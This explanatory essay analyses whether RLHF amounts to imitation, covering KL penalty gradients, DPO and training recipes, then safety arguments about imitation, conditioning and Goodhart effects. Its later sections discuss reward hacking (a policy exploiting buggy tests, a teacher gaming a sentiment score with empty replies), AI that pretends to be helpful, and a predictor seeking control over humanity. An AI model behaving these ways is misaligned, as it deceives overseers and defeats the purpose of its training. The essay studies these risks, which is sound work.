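Song and colleagues (2024) proved that DPO needs the comparisons to cover more of the possible responses than online RLHF does, because DPO can't otherwise keep the policy close to the reference model. Response D illustrates this problem. Swamy and colleagues accept it as part of the explanation for the gap between DPO and online RLHF, but adding an explicit reverse-KL penalty to DPO doesn't fully close that gap. Their online and offline runs still differed even though they used the same regulariser.

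Extra samples might also make optimisation easier even when the original data already determine the solution, as filling in more cells makes a Sudoku easier. To test this, they added prompts from the fine-tuning dataset and had the reward model rank new summaries for them. This nearly tripled the training set, but the win rate barely changed. The result is evidence against the idea that training simply needed more of these generated examples, although other kinds might have helped more.

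Reward models may benefit more than policies from varied data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many models, so to test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which the fine-tuned model wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o labelled the comparisons. Online training from that model now did about as well as offline DPO. But a round of online training still improved the offline DPO policy.

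In the same paper, an ordinary reward model predicted held-out preferences more accurately than a model whose score had to be a sum of token log-probabilities, and the implicit reward in DPO was less accurate still. The more accurate models were also better at choosing the best of many new summaries. These results fit the idea that reward models generalise better, but they don't explain why networks with the same starting point and data should differ.

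#### Judging may be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues prefer the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model scores a completed response, but a policy must choose each token in light of everything that could follow, so its probabilities must encode the soft value of every prefix. They compare this to a maze, where checking a path only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy needs the right direction in every cell.

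If training favours simple functions, a limited dataset may be enough to learn a good reward model but not a good policy. The online stage then optimises a policy for this simple reward model, which rules out many policies that fit the comparisons equally well. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, RLHF gives the same result as maximum likelihood restricted to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Nobody has an easy way to impose that restriction directly, so the two-stage procedure is useful even if it isn't necessary in principle.

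Several results agree with this account. A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best summary as one of the same size, and a much larger one was no better. The explanation also predicts that the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, which they tested in two ways:

- They asked for two-word summaries, which require hardly any planning. Online training then improved the win rate by about 1 point at most.
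- They replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written reference summary. To score a summary this way, a model would have to know the reference text, and in that case it could simply write it. Online training brought no improvement, while another epoch of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so there had been room to improve.

These tests are the best evidence for the explanation. They also count against the idea that a more aggressive target produced the whole gain, since that target would have been just as aggressive on the two modified tasks. But both changes affect more than the difficulty of judging. Two-word summaries leave less room for variety, and a reward model that can't learn ROUGE-L will score summaries poorly whatever the reason. All the experiments also used fairly small models on summarisation. If the explanation is right, the online advantage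 should be larger on tasks that need longer planning and should disappear with unlimited preference data. Swamy and colleagues saw no sign of the gap closing as they increased the data up to the full dataset.

#### No new human information

A reward model contains no more information about human preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and sampling from the policy can't add any. Swamy and colleagues cite the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't create information about its source. They add that one could in theory compute the target from the reward model without on-policy samples, by working backwards from complete responses to find the soft value of every prefix.

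Both points are correct, but they assume unlimited computation. The backward calculation covers every possible response, so it is as impractical as computing Z. With sampling, we only need to evaluate the reward on responses that the policy is likely to write. A reward model can also score new responses, but its scores depend on how its network generalises, which adds an assumption about preferences that the comparisons alone don't contain. If this assumption is wrong for the responses that training finds, scoring more samples with the same reward model won't reveal the error, but new human labels on those responses could.

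## Does RLHF as practised optimise this objective?

The reverse-KL identity holds for an objective with a fixed reward, a fixed reference model and a positive β. Training programs estimate gradients from samples, and some widely used ones follow the gradient of a different objective. Many recent recipes also set β to zero, and the objective then no longer defines a single target policy.

### Two places for the penalty

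The older method puts the KL penalty inside the reward. Once the policy has generated a response, the program computes log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), multiplies it by β and subtracts the result from the reward model's score. The optimiser then treats the difference as a constant. Lambert's textbook chapter *Regularization* gives this as the reference implementation.

The KL penalty can also go in the training loss. The program estimates the KL at each token, adds β times the estimate to the loss, and differentiates the whole loss automatically. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) credits GRPO with making this placement popular.

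The two placements give different gradients because an average over the policy's own samples depends on the weights in two ways. Let k(y) be any estimate of the KL computed from a sampled response y. By the product rule,

∇E_πθ[k(y)] = E_πθ[∇k(y)] + E_πθ[k(y)·∇log π_θ(y)].

The first term comes from the change in the estimate for responses already written, and the second from the change in which responses the policy writes. Putting the estimate in the loss gives only the first term, because automatic differentiation can't pass through sampling, while putting it in the reward gives only the second. Whether either term alone is the right gradient depends on the estimator.

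### What the common estimators do

Take a response of one token, and start with the plain log-ratio, which programmers call k1:

k1 = log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)).

The average of k1 over the policy's samples is exactly the reverse KL to the reference model. The reference model doesn't depend on θ, so ∇k1 = ∇log π_θ. This averages to zero over the policy's samples, as it did in the earlier gradient of the reverse KL, because the probabilities always add up to one.

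Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds only noise to the gradient and, on average, does not move the policy towards the reference model, however large β is. Putting k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, because the term this leaves out is zero on average.

GRPO uses a different estimator, k3. With ρ = π_ref(y)/π_θ(y),

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

The average of ρ over the policy's samples is Σ π_ref(y) = 1, so the extra part ρ − 1 averages zero and k3 also measures the reverse KL correctly. It is never negative and usually varies less than k1, which is why people prefer it. For the gradient, note that ∇ρ = −ρ·∇log π_θ. Therefore

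∇k3 = ∇log π_θ − ρ·∇log π_θ.

The first part again averages zero. The second gives

−Σ π_θ(y)·(π_ref(y)/π_θ(y))·∇log π_θ(y) = −Σ π_ref(y)·∇log π_θ(y) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π_θ).

This is the gradient of forward KL, which supervised fine-tuning on tokens sampled from the reference model would also give. In a longer response, the same calculation applies at every prefix, and the prefixes come from the model being trained. GRPO's penalty therefore has the same average gradient as DAgger with a logarithmic loss and the reference model as the expert. This is imitation in the ordinary sense, but of the model that training starts from, not of the RLHF target.

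Tang and Munos (2025) derive both results in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, which uses "reverse KL" for the direction called forward here. They describe the pull from k3 as incidental because it comes entirely from the ρ − 1 term added to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by any number λ leaves the KL estimate correct on average but multiplies the pull by λ.

The numbers below are for three possible tokens to which the reference model assigns equal probability. Each entry is the gradient of the penalty with respect to the logit of the first token, which the policy overproduces. If the gradient is positive, training pushes that token's probability back down towards the reference.

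| Estimator and place | Policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Policy (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward (correct) | 0.168 | 0.090 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss, as in GRPO | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.002 | −0.557 |

While the policy is near the reference model, the k3 estimator of the KL divergence has almost the same effect as the correct penalty when used in the loss. Once the policy has concentrated on one token, k3 pulls it back towards the reference about seven times as strongly as the correct penalty would. When k3 is used in the reward instead, the expected gradient is the correct gradient minus the forward-KL gradient. These two gradients nearly cancel at first, but later their difference pushes the policy further from the reference.

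The different gradient also leads to a different optimum. In the three-response example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the RLHF target is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). With a forward-KL penalty, the optimum is instead (0.647, 0.220, 0.133). In Tang and Munos's simulations with 100 options, policies trained with k3 in the loss approached the forward-KL optimum and did not reach the RLHF target.

In long responses, a loss that adds up separate KL estimates for each token also ignores how each token affects later prefixes, as do common versions of on-policy distillation. Tang and Munos therefore call even the correct token-level gradient only a partial one. With k3, the gradient of this loss isn't even part of the gradient of a standard divergence between whole responses, since forward KL would need prefixes from the reference model.

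Unlike k1, k2 (half the squared log-ratio) gives a biased estimate of the KL, but its gradient, log(π_θ/π_ref)·∇log π_θ, averages to the correct one for a single token. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2, and notes that even the k2 gradient becomes biased when the samples come from an older version of the policy.

### How much the wrong gradient matters

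Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems and plotted reward against distance from the reference model. With k1 in the loss, the policy moved furthest for a given reward, as one would expect with no penalty. The correct gradient gave about the same curve as k3 in the loss. They suggest that these runs stayed so close to the reference model that the direction of the KL hardly mattered, and that longer runs might show a difference.

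The estimators did differ when the distance was large. A second experiment used on-policy distillation to train the 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, which took the place of π_ref. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while using k3 in the loss reduced it only a little. The gradient for whole responses worked better than either.

Shah and colleagues compared all four combinations of k1 and k3 in the reward and the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, with β between 0.05 and 1. With k1 in the loss, some runs became unstable and the stable ones resembled training without a penalty. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β, which fits the sign change in the table above. The other two combinations were stable, and k1 in the reward scored higher. At β = 0.05, its average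 advantage over k3 in the loss was:

| Model | Mathematics | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

Shah and colleagues take these relative improvements as a reason to prefer the correct gradient, but the strength of the penalty may explain part of the difference. Larger values of β lowered scores under both methods, and the same β can pull the policy more strongly toward the reference model through k3. In their code-reasoning experiment, the best run had no penalty.

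So two teams can state the same objective with the same β and train towards different policies. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put k1 in the reward in three popular training libraries. Lambert finds that the current version of open-instruct, the codebase mentioned earlier, applies its β of 0.05 directly in the loss.

### Targets that move

Even with the correct gradient, the target stays fixed only if the reward, the reference model and β do. The first paper to apply RLHF to language models adjusted β during training. According to Lambert, it set a desired KL, and a controller raised β when the measured KL was too high and lowered it when it was too low. Each adjustment was at most 2%, so β could double in 35 steps. The method therefore set a distance from the reference model and let the target move until the policy settled at that distance. Later practice mostly returned to a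 small fixed β or to none.

The reference model can change too. Lambert notes that it is sometimes an earlier checkpoint from the same reinforcement learning run. Each reset of the reference gives reward more weight, as in the second round of training in Swamy and colleagues' experiment, so repeated resets act like lowering β. Refitting the reward model during training, as Christiano and colleagues did with the simulated robot, changes r, so the policy's target changes with each refit.

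Other departures affect the route more than the target:

- PPO's clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set factor, often 1.2, relative to the policy that wrote the sample. It restarts from the new policy with every batch, so 50 batches could still multiply a probability by about 9,100.
- Early stopping leaves the policy somewhere between the reference model and the target. The result depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, neither of which appears in the objective.
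- Stale samples arise when some machines generate responses while others have already updated the policy. None of the four combinations above then gives the correct gradient for whole responses. In Shah and colleagues' experiments with a deliberately large lag, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss nevertheless kept training stable where it was unstable without a penalty.

The objective for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, also included the average log-probability of documents from the pretraining data. Lambert explains that the team added this term to reverse a drop in performance on standard language tasks. Maximising this term is behaviour cloning on human-written text, so this version of RLHF did imitate a fixed dataset, but the reverse-KL derivation leaves the term out.

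### Who still uses a penalty?

Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations in 2026 still penalise KL from a reference model. Training on verifiable rewards has largely dropped this penalty. A program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a reward model, so there is less reason to keep the policy close to the reference. Dropping the penalty also removes the need to keep the reference model in memory.

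| Recipe | Penalty towards a reference model | Account |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | k3 in the loss | Shah and colleagues |
| DAPO (2025) | None | Shah and colleagues |
| GLM-5 (2026) | None, to speed up improvement | Lambert |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | None, and no reference model | Lambert |
| TMax (2026) | None in the final version | Lambert, a co-author |

TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, sets β to zero because a small KL penalty lowered the reward in experiments, even though it made collapses less severe.

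### What remains when β is zero

Without the penalty, the objective is the average reward. Suppose the starting model answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 30% of the time, both correct, and is wrong the remaining 10%. Any policy that always answers A or B earns the maximum reward of 1, so all such policies are optimal, whether they write only A, only B or a mixture.

If β is positive but very small, the objective has a single target, which keeps the starting model's two-to-one ratio. As β shrinks towards zero, the target approaches (2/3, 1/3). At exactly zero, that mixture is no longer the only optimum, and the outcome depends on the algorithm and the starting point. One can still pick an optimal policy after the run and call it the target, but the objective does not determine that choice.

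Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, find that even without a KL penalty, policy-gradient training favours solutions to a task that are close in KL to the starting model. Their theorem treats each update as two steps. The first keeps only the correct responses from the current policy, which gives the always-correct distribution with the lowest KL to that policy. The second fits the policy to this distribution. Under the theorem's conditions, repeating these steps leads to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(π‖π_0), where π_0 is the starting model. In the example, this policy is again (2/3, 1/3), so training with β = 0 would end at the limit of the RLHF target as β approaches zero.

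The theorem requires a family of policies with a special geometry, which, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge, neural networks don't generally have. It also assumes that each update fits the correct responses almost perfectly, whereas real updates take small steps. If A, B and the wrong answer each have their own logit, following the exact gradient in small steps raises the ratio of A to B from 2 to 4 by the time the success rate reaches 99%. A policy with that ratio, (0.8, 0.2), has a KL of 0.15 from the starting model, compared with the minimum of 0.11. Supervised training on a dataset that always answers B would raise the KL to 1.20. In this example, policy gradients stay fairly close to the starting model but don't find the closest solution.

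#### The evidence for staying close

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They used reinforcement learning with a reward for success and no KL penalty, and compared it with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. For the mathematics and chemistry tasks, stronger models wrote the demonstrations. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning weakened them, most of all after training on mathematics.

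To find out why, they built a small task in which a network labels a handwritten digit and any digit with the same parity counts as correct. In this task, the KL between the starting model and the trained model, measured on the new task's inputs, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method. In the language models it explained 71%. They measured KL(π_0‖π), whereas their theorem uses KL(π‖π_0), but in the small task the theorem's direction predicted forgetting nearly as well.

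Supervised training on correct labels computed to move the small network least caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. When a second network was trained to copy the outputs of one trained by reinforcement learning, the two forgot roughly the same amount. So supervised imitation can preserve old abilities if its demonstrations are close to what the model already does.

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples and makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately on the chemistry task. A version that only reinforced correct samples behaved like GRPO, while an offline method that also made wrong answers less likely behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The model therefore seems to stay close to its starting point because it trains on its own samples.

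In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with the KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). The balance between learning and forgetting was similar in both cases, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. They also found that supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting if the model wrote a new set of training responses at the start of each epoch, but that writing them only once, before training, wasn't enough.

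Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning does not always preserve old abilities. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that handle images and text on five recent tasks in sequence, from medical questions to navigation. Standard reinforcement learning caused severe forgetting, and GRPO's penalty made new tasks harder to learn without preventing it. They argue that earlier tests used old datasets, which the models might have seen in pretraining, or a narrow range of tasks.

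They attribute this to the penalty comparing the policies only on prompts from the current task. If the model is learning to read financial charts, a penalty on chart questions doesn't directly restrain its answers to medical ones. Luo and colleagues prove that a small KL on the old task's prompts, averaged over the old policy's prefixes, limits the loss of performance on that task. The KL on new prompts can substitute for it only when the two tasks are similar. Shenfeld and colleagues' measure worked well on their tasks, but Luo and colleagues' results suggest that it won't work on every sequence of tasks.

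### Tools and long tasks

A model that searches the web or runs programs writes only part of its transcript. The probability of a whole episode is the product of the model's probabilities for its own tokens and the environment's probabilities for its replies. The environment's probabilities are the same under the policy and the reference model, so they cancel in the KL penalty. They don't cancel when one reweights whole episodes by exp(r/β), because that makes environment replies that lead to high reward more likely, and the model can't change the environment's probabilities.

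In the earlier choice between a safe answer worth 1.2 and a search worth 2 or 0, the identity still holds for whole episodes at β = 1, with log Z = 1.324. But the best policy achieves an objective of only 1.105, because its reverse KL to the reweighted episodes can't fall below 0.219. Training can't close that gap, because that would require the search engine to return better results.

The earlier formulas for the soft value and the next-token probabilities still give the best policy for the choices that the model does make, with one change. In place of V*(sa), the soft value after action a, they use an ordinary average over the environment's possible replies. If the reward arrives at the end of the episode, this average is

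Q*(s,a) = E_env[V*(next state)].

The value-gap lemma measures the distance to this step-by-step policy, so the reverse-KL interpretation still holds for that policy. If what the model wrote determines every reply, as with a calculator, the average has only one term and the two calculations give the same result.

At smaller values of β, the reweighted episodes and the best policy can differ greatly. With β = 0.1, 99.9% of the reweighted episodes begin with a search, because successful searches receive almost all the weight. The best policy searches only 12% of the time, since the safe answer is worth more on average. A model that copied the first actions of the reweighted episodes would take a bad gamble nearly every time.

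Long tasks also bring practical problems that a reference model doesn't address. Lambert reports that TMax's instabilities were absent below five assistant turns and increased past ten. Episodes may start under one version of the policy and finish under another, and the generation and training software can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Recent recipes therefore compare the policy being trained with the one that produced the samples, and ignore tokens on which the two differ too much. This limits the drift between sampling and training but doesn't pull the model back towards its starting point.

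## What does the answer change for safety arguments?

Many alignment researchers think that imitation is safer than reinforcement learning, so it matters to them whether RLHF counts as imitation. Some of their arguments require a human demonstrator, some require a fixed dataset that people wrote, and some require only that the policy stay close to the reference model.

### Why copying people might be safe

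Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, give a simple version of the argument. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and few people with such control would let humanity die out. A system that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person. Imitation learning makes a system harder to tell apart from people, so an advanced imitator would be very unlikely to cause extinction.

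A related argument is that a system that copies people picks up some of their values, even if nobody can write down what human values are, because people are already pursuing things they care about when they write or give advice.

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a 2026 essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), claims that in practice an AI can achieve impressive feats only by searching for actions that bring about some outcome or by imitating skilled humans. It argues that search is ruthless by default because it uses any means available, but that imitation avoids this because the people being copied aren't ruthless. The essay credits imitation with nearly all of what language models can do, but a footnote limits "imitative learning" to pretraining, so RLHF doesn't count. A commenter objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so older evidence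 about the source of these abilities may be out of date.

Some researchers doubt that imitation is safe even with a human demonstrator. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) points out that human decisions come from planning, so a good imitator may contain a planner, which could have goals of its own. Cohen and Hutter try to rebut this and five other arguments. In one of the others, Yudkowsky argues that accurate prediction may require a component that decides what to think about, and that this component would seek control over humanity to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that the component's choices have only ever had visible effects inside a computation. The simplest model that fits its experience is one in which they affect nothing else, so it would have no reason to try to influence the outside world.

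A harder objection to answer is that nobody has ever had the power to take total control of humanity, so we have no data on what a person would do with it.

Even if imitation is safe, the argument covers only systems that training pushes towards human behaviour. RLHF pushes a model towards responses that human judges rate highly, even if the judges never demonstrated them. The simulated robot learned its backflips this way. If the reward model gives its highest score to a response that no person would write, the RLHF target makes that response more probable.

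### Does RLHF lose this protection?

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano defends his early work on the method. One commenter argued that a pretrained model is safe in roughly the way ordinary text is, because it approximates the distribution of real-world text, and that RLHF changes this distribution in ways that are hard to foresee. Rewarding politeness, for example, trains the model to predict a world like ours except that people are more polite, which may affect many other things.

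A defender of RLHF replied that almost all of the differences under discussion come from supervised fine-tuning. The defender also didn't see which safety property a model loses when it predicts human demonstrators instead of internet text. The commenter agreed that the concern applies to supervised fine-tuning too. But the defender did think imitation is safer for one simple reason, which is that an imitator won't deliberately do things its demonstrator wouldn't, whereas a model trained with RLHF may find creative and harmful ways to get reward.

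This reason depends on where the target comes from, not on the training algorithm. DPO has the same target as RLHF, so switching to DPO doesn't restore the protection. On-policy distillation from a trustworthy teacher might provide it.

### RLHF as conditioning

Some researchers hope that RLHF preserves the safety of a pretrained model. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues discuss using a pretrained model purely as a predictor, which takes an observation and predicts what else would be true or what would come next, in *Interactions with other approaches*, part of a series based on *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that RLHF produces the same predictor, conditioned on some further fact, rather than an agent with goals. The Bayesian reading supports this, since the RLHF target is the reference model updated on the reward.

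Some rewards correspond to a clear condition. If the reward is 1 when a cat is in a camera's view and 0 otherwise, maximising it is like conditioning on a cat being there. But if people reward images they find beautiful, the model might condition on a more beautiful world, on the rater's personal taste, or on somebody who wants the rater's approval. Similarly, a reward for helpfulness might select "a very helpful AI" or "an AI pretending to be helpful". Both AIs can earn the same reward in training and behave differently later.

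Hubinger and colleagues suggest using the log of a probability as the reward. The probability could be a person's estimate of the chance that a response is true. At β = 1, exp(r/β) equals that probability, so if the estimates are right, the target is the reference model conditioned on truth. This fails at other values of β. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being true and another has a 50% chance. At β = 1, the target multiplies the reference model's odds of the first over the second by 1.8, as Bayes' rule requires. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.8^10, or 357, which is the same as counting the evidence ten times.

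A more basic problem with using the algebra as a safety argument is that almost any policy is the target for some reward. Even a model that deceives its users is the reference model updated on some condition, so the algebra doesn't separate safe conditions from dangerous ones. It also describes only the probabilities of responses. Two networks could assign the same probabilities on the training prompts but compute them in different ways and behave differently on new prompts.

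Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it is very hard to tell whether a trained model is still a predictor. They see mode collapse as a warning sign, because an exact Bayesian update shouldn't get stuck on one of several equally good answers. They also see a possible benefit in using a reverse KL towards the human distribution. Pretraining minimises a forward KL, which leaves a model with some probability on text that no human would write, and a reverse KL would penalise such text. RLHF would provide this benefit only if the reward measured how likely people are to write a response, but reward models measure how much labellers prefer it.

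They also worry that training a model on its own outputs makes it more likely to predict what an AI would write and can create self-fulfilling predictions. Behaviour cloning on a fixed set of human texts avoids the problem, but RLHF trains on fresh samples from the model.

### What a small KL divergence guarantees

Closeness to the reference model does limit some kinds of bad behaviour. Let q be the probability that the reference model shows some behaviour, and p the probability that the trained policy does. Sorting responses into those that show the behaviour and those that don't can't increase the KL divergence, so

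KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For a given KL divergence, this formula gives the largest possible p:

| Frequency under the reference model | Largest share at 0.1 nats | Largest share at 1 nat | Largest share at 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 36% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% |

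The limit is useful for rare behaviour when the KL divergence is well below 1 nat, but it weakens quickly as the divergence grows. At the divergence that the Pythia 2.8B summarisation run reached, a behaviour that the reference model shows once in 70 billion responses could appear in nearly every response.

The KL divergence is also an average over prompts. An average of 0.1 nats could mean 10 nats on 1% of prompts and no change on the rest, so a policy could be close to the reference model overall and still behave very differently on a few topics.

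A small KL divergence also does not correct a mistaken reward. Suppose a reference model solves a programming task properly 1% of the time and exploits a bug in the tests 5% of the time, and the tests accept both. As β approaches zero, the target exploits the bug in five out of six responses. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only 2.8 nats, because the reference model already exploits the bug 5% of the time.

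### Catastrophic Goodhart

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies when a KL penalty can prevent this. It writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is a response's true value and X is the reward model's error. Whether the penalty works depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

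Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference model's responses have heavy-tailed rewards with a finite mean, then for any reward M and any positive ε, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference model below ε. If true value is light-tailed, its average must approach the reference model's average as the KL divergence approaches zero. Average reward can therefore increase without limit while average true value stays close to the reference model's, which they call "catastrophic Goodhart".

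The proof takes all responses with a reward above some high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t. This raises the average reward by about c or more. The KL divergence is approximately

(c/t)·log(c/(t·P(U > t))).

If c = 10 and t = 10,000, the policy gives these responses 0.1% of the time. If the tail is heavy, with P(U > t) = 1/t³, the KL divergence is about 0.02 nats and falls to 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000. If the tail is light, with P(U > t) = e^(−t), the KL divergence is about 10 nats at both thresholds.

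A heavy-tailed reward also undermines the imitation reading of RLHF, because the normalising sum Z is then infinite for every β and there is no target policy to imitate. Real models have a maximum response length, so there are finitely many responses and Z is finite, but a few extremely overrated responses could still dominate the target.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, reward and KL divergence would probably both grow, which might let true value grow too. They are more worried about setups that cap the KL divergence at a fixed value. Selecting responses by reward doesn't avoid the problem either. Under slightly stronger assumptions, including that value and error are independent, they prove that the average true value of responses above a reward threshold returns to its original level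 as the threshold rises. This result also weakens the case that conditioning on high reward is safe.

If errors are light-tailed, the target's average true value can grow without limit as β approaches zero. This happens when value and error are independent, value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, and the reward has a continuous distribution. It can fail if error depends on value. In one example, errors are large for mediocre responses, whose true value is between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Overrated mediocre responses then get nearly all of the highest scores, so stricter selection can't bring the average true value above 1.

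To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, and so light-tailed, as were the Pythia model's scores on random tokens. Starling's scores on 30,000 random strings were ambiguous. A separate search for strings that Starling scores highly found none better than one so improbable under the Llama model that a policy using it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from that model. The policy's average reward would rise by less than 0.03 points.

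This is some evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings. It doesn't show that the KL penalty solves the problem of reward errors. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score fell under heavy optimisation, which shouldn't happen with independent, light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on true value, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain the success of RLHF. They also note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but the programming tests above give a bounded reward and their target still exploits the bug.

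### Close to an imitator but far from people

A policy close to the reference model may still be far from the people that model learned to predict. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that this can happen because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Suppose a person never takes a certain action and a model gives it a probability of 0.001. The forward KL from the person to the model is about 0.001, so the model predicts the person very well. A policy identical to the model has zero KL divergence from it, but the KL divergence from the policy to the person is infinite, because the policy sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

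The problem is worst in unfamiliar situations, where a careful predictor can rule out few actions. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its program. Each hypothesis about how people act has a modified version that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and then predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward. Both versions fit the past data equally well, so the modified one keeps its share of the weight.

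If the modification takes 20 extra bits, that share is about one in a million. A policy can then switch to maximising reward after the event with a total KL divergence of about 14 nats, no matter how long it continues. More training data helps only by making the simplest event that hasn't yet happened more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows extremely slowly.

They also ran an experiment with the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. A policy trained with PPO wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified base model wrote the student's. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. The policy's KL divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

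With 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the classifier scored its empty replies as neutral, with a reward of 0.5 out of 1. Most of the KL cost came from the first few empty lines, since Mixtral readily continues a simple pattern once it has started. With 10 nats, the policy moved towards empty replies but couldn't keep them up reliably. GPT-3.5 judged the original model the better teacher in 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat policies and 84.7% with the 10-nat ones.

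Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. Since e^10 is about 22,000, they infer that the policy was probably more than 10 nats from human behaviour, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the model. Longer conversations with the same total KL limit had an equal or higher share of empty lines, so a low KL divergence per token isn't reassuring.

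The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a policy can, with only a small KL penalty, exploit a simple pattern that the reference model gives some probability, but it doesn't show that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are generally simple. The theorem also concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can build.

Their proposed remedy builds on *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator for help. If the set contains the correct model, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so any policy within b nats of the imitator is also within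 b nats of the demonstrator. Requests for help become rare over time. However, nobody has a practical way to approximate this imitator at scale, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) raises a similar concern about the character a chatbot learns to play. Pretraining data contain no examples of a superintelligent AI. If reinforcement learning makes a model superintelligent, the model must extrapolate how its character would behave, and the result may not be what people would want.

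### Which facts does RLHF supply?

| Safety argument | What it depends on | Does RLHF supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| An imitator does only what people would do | A human demonstrator | No, people judge the responses but don't define the target by their own behaviour |
| Copied actions carry human values | A human demonstrator | Only indirectly, through the reference model's training data and the labellers' preferences |
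| Human data keep a model from predicting AI systems | A fixed dataset that people wrote | No, the model trains on its own responses |
| RLHF safely conditions a predictor | Closeness to the target, and a reward that selects a safe condition | The objective favours closeness to the target, but nothing in it makes the condition safe |
| Rare bad behaviour stays rare | Closeness to a reference model that almost never shows it | Yes, if the KL divergence is small on the prompts that matter |
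| A KL penalty keeps the policy close to trusted people | Closeness to those people, not only to a model of them | No, the penalty measures distance from the model |

Calling RLHF imitation doesn't change any of these answers. For rare bad behaviour, the measured KL divergence matters more than the label. When β is zero, the objective doesn't limit that divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the trained model tends to stay near the starting model, but it isn't guaranteed to.
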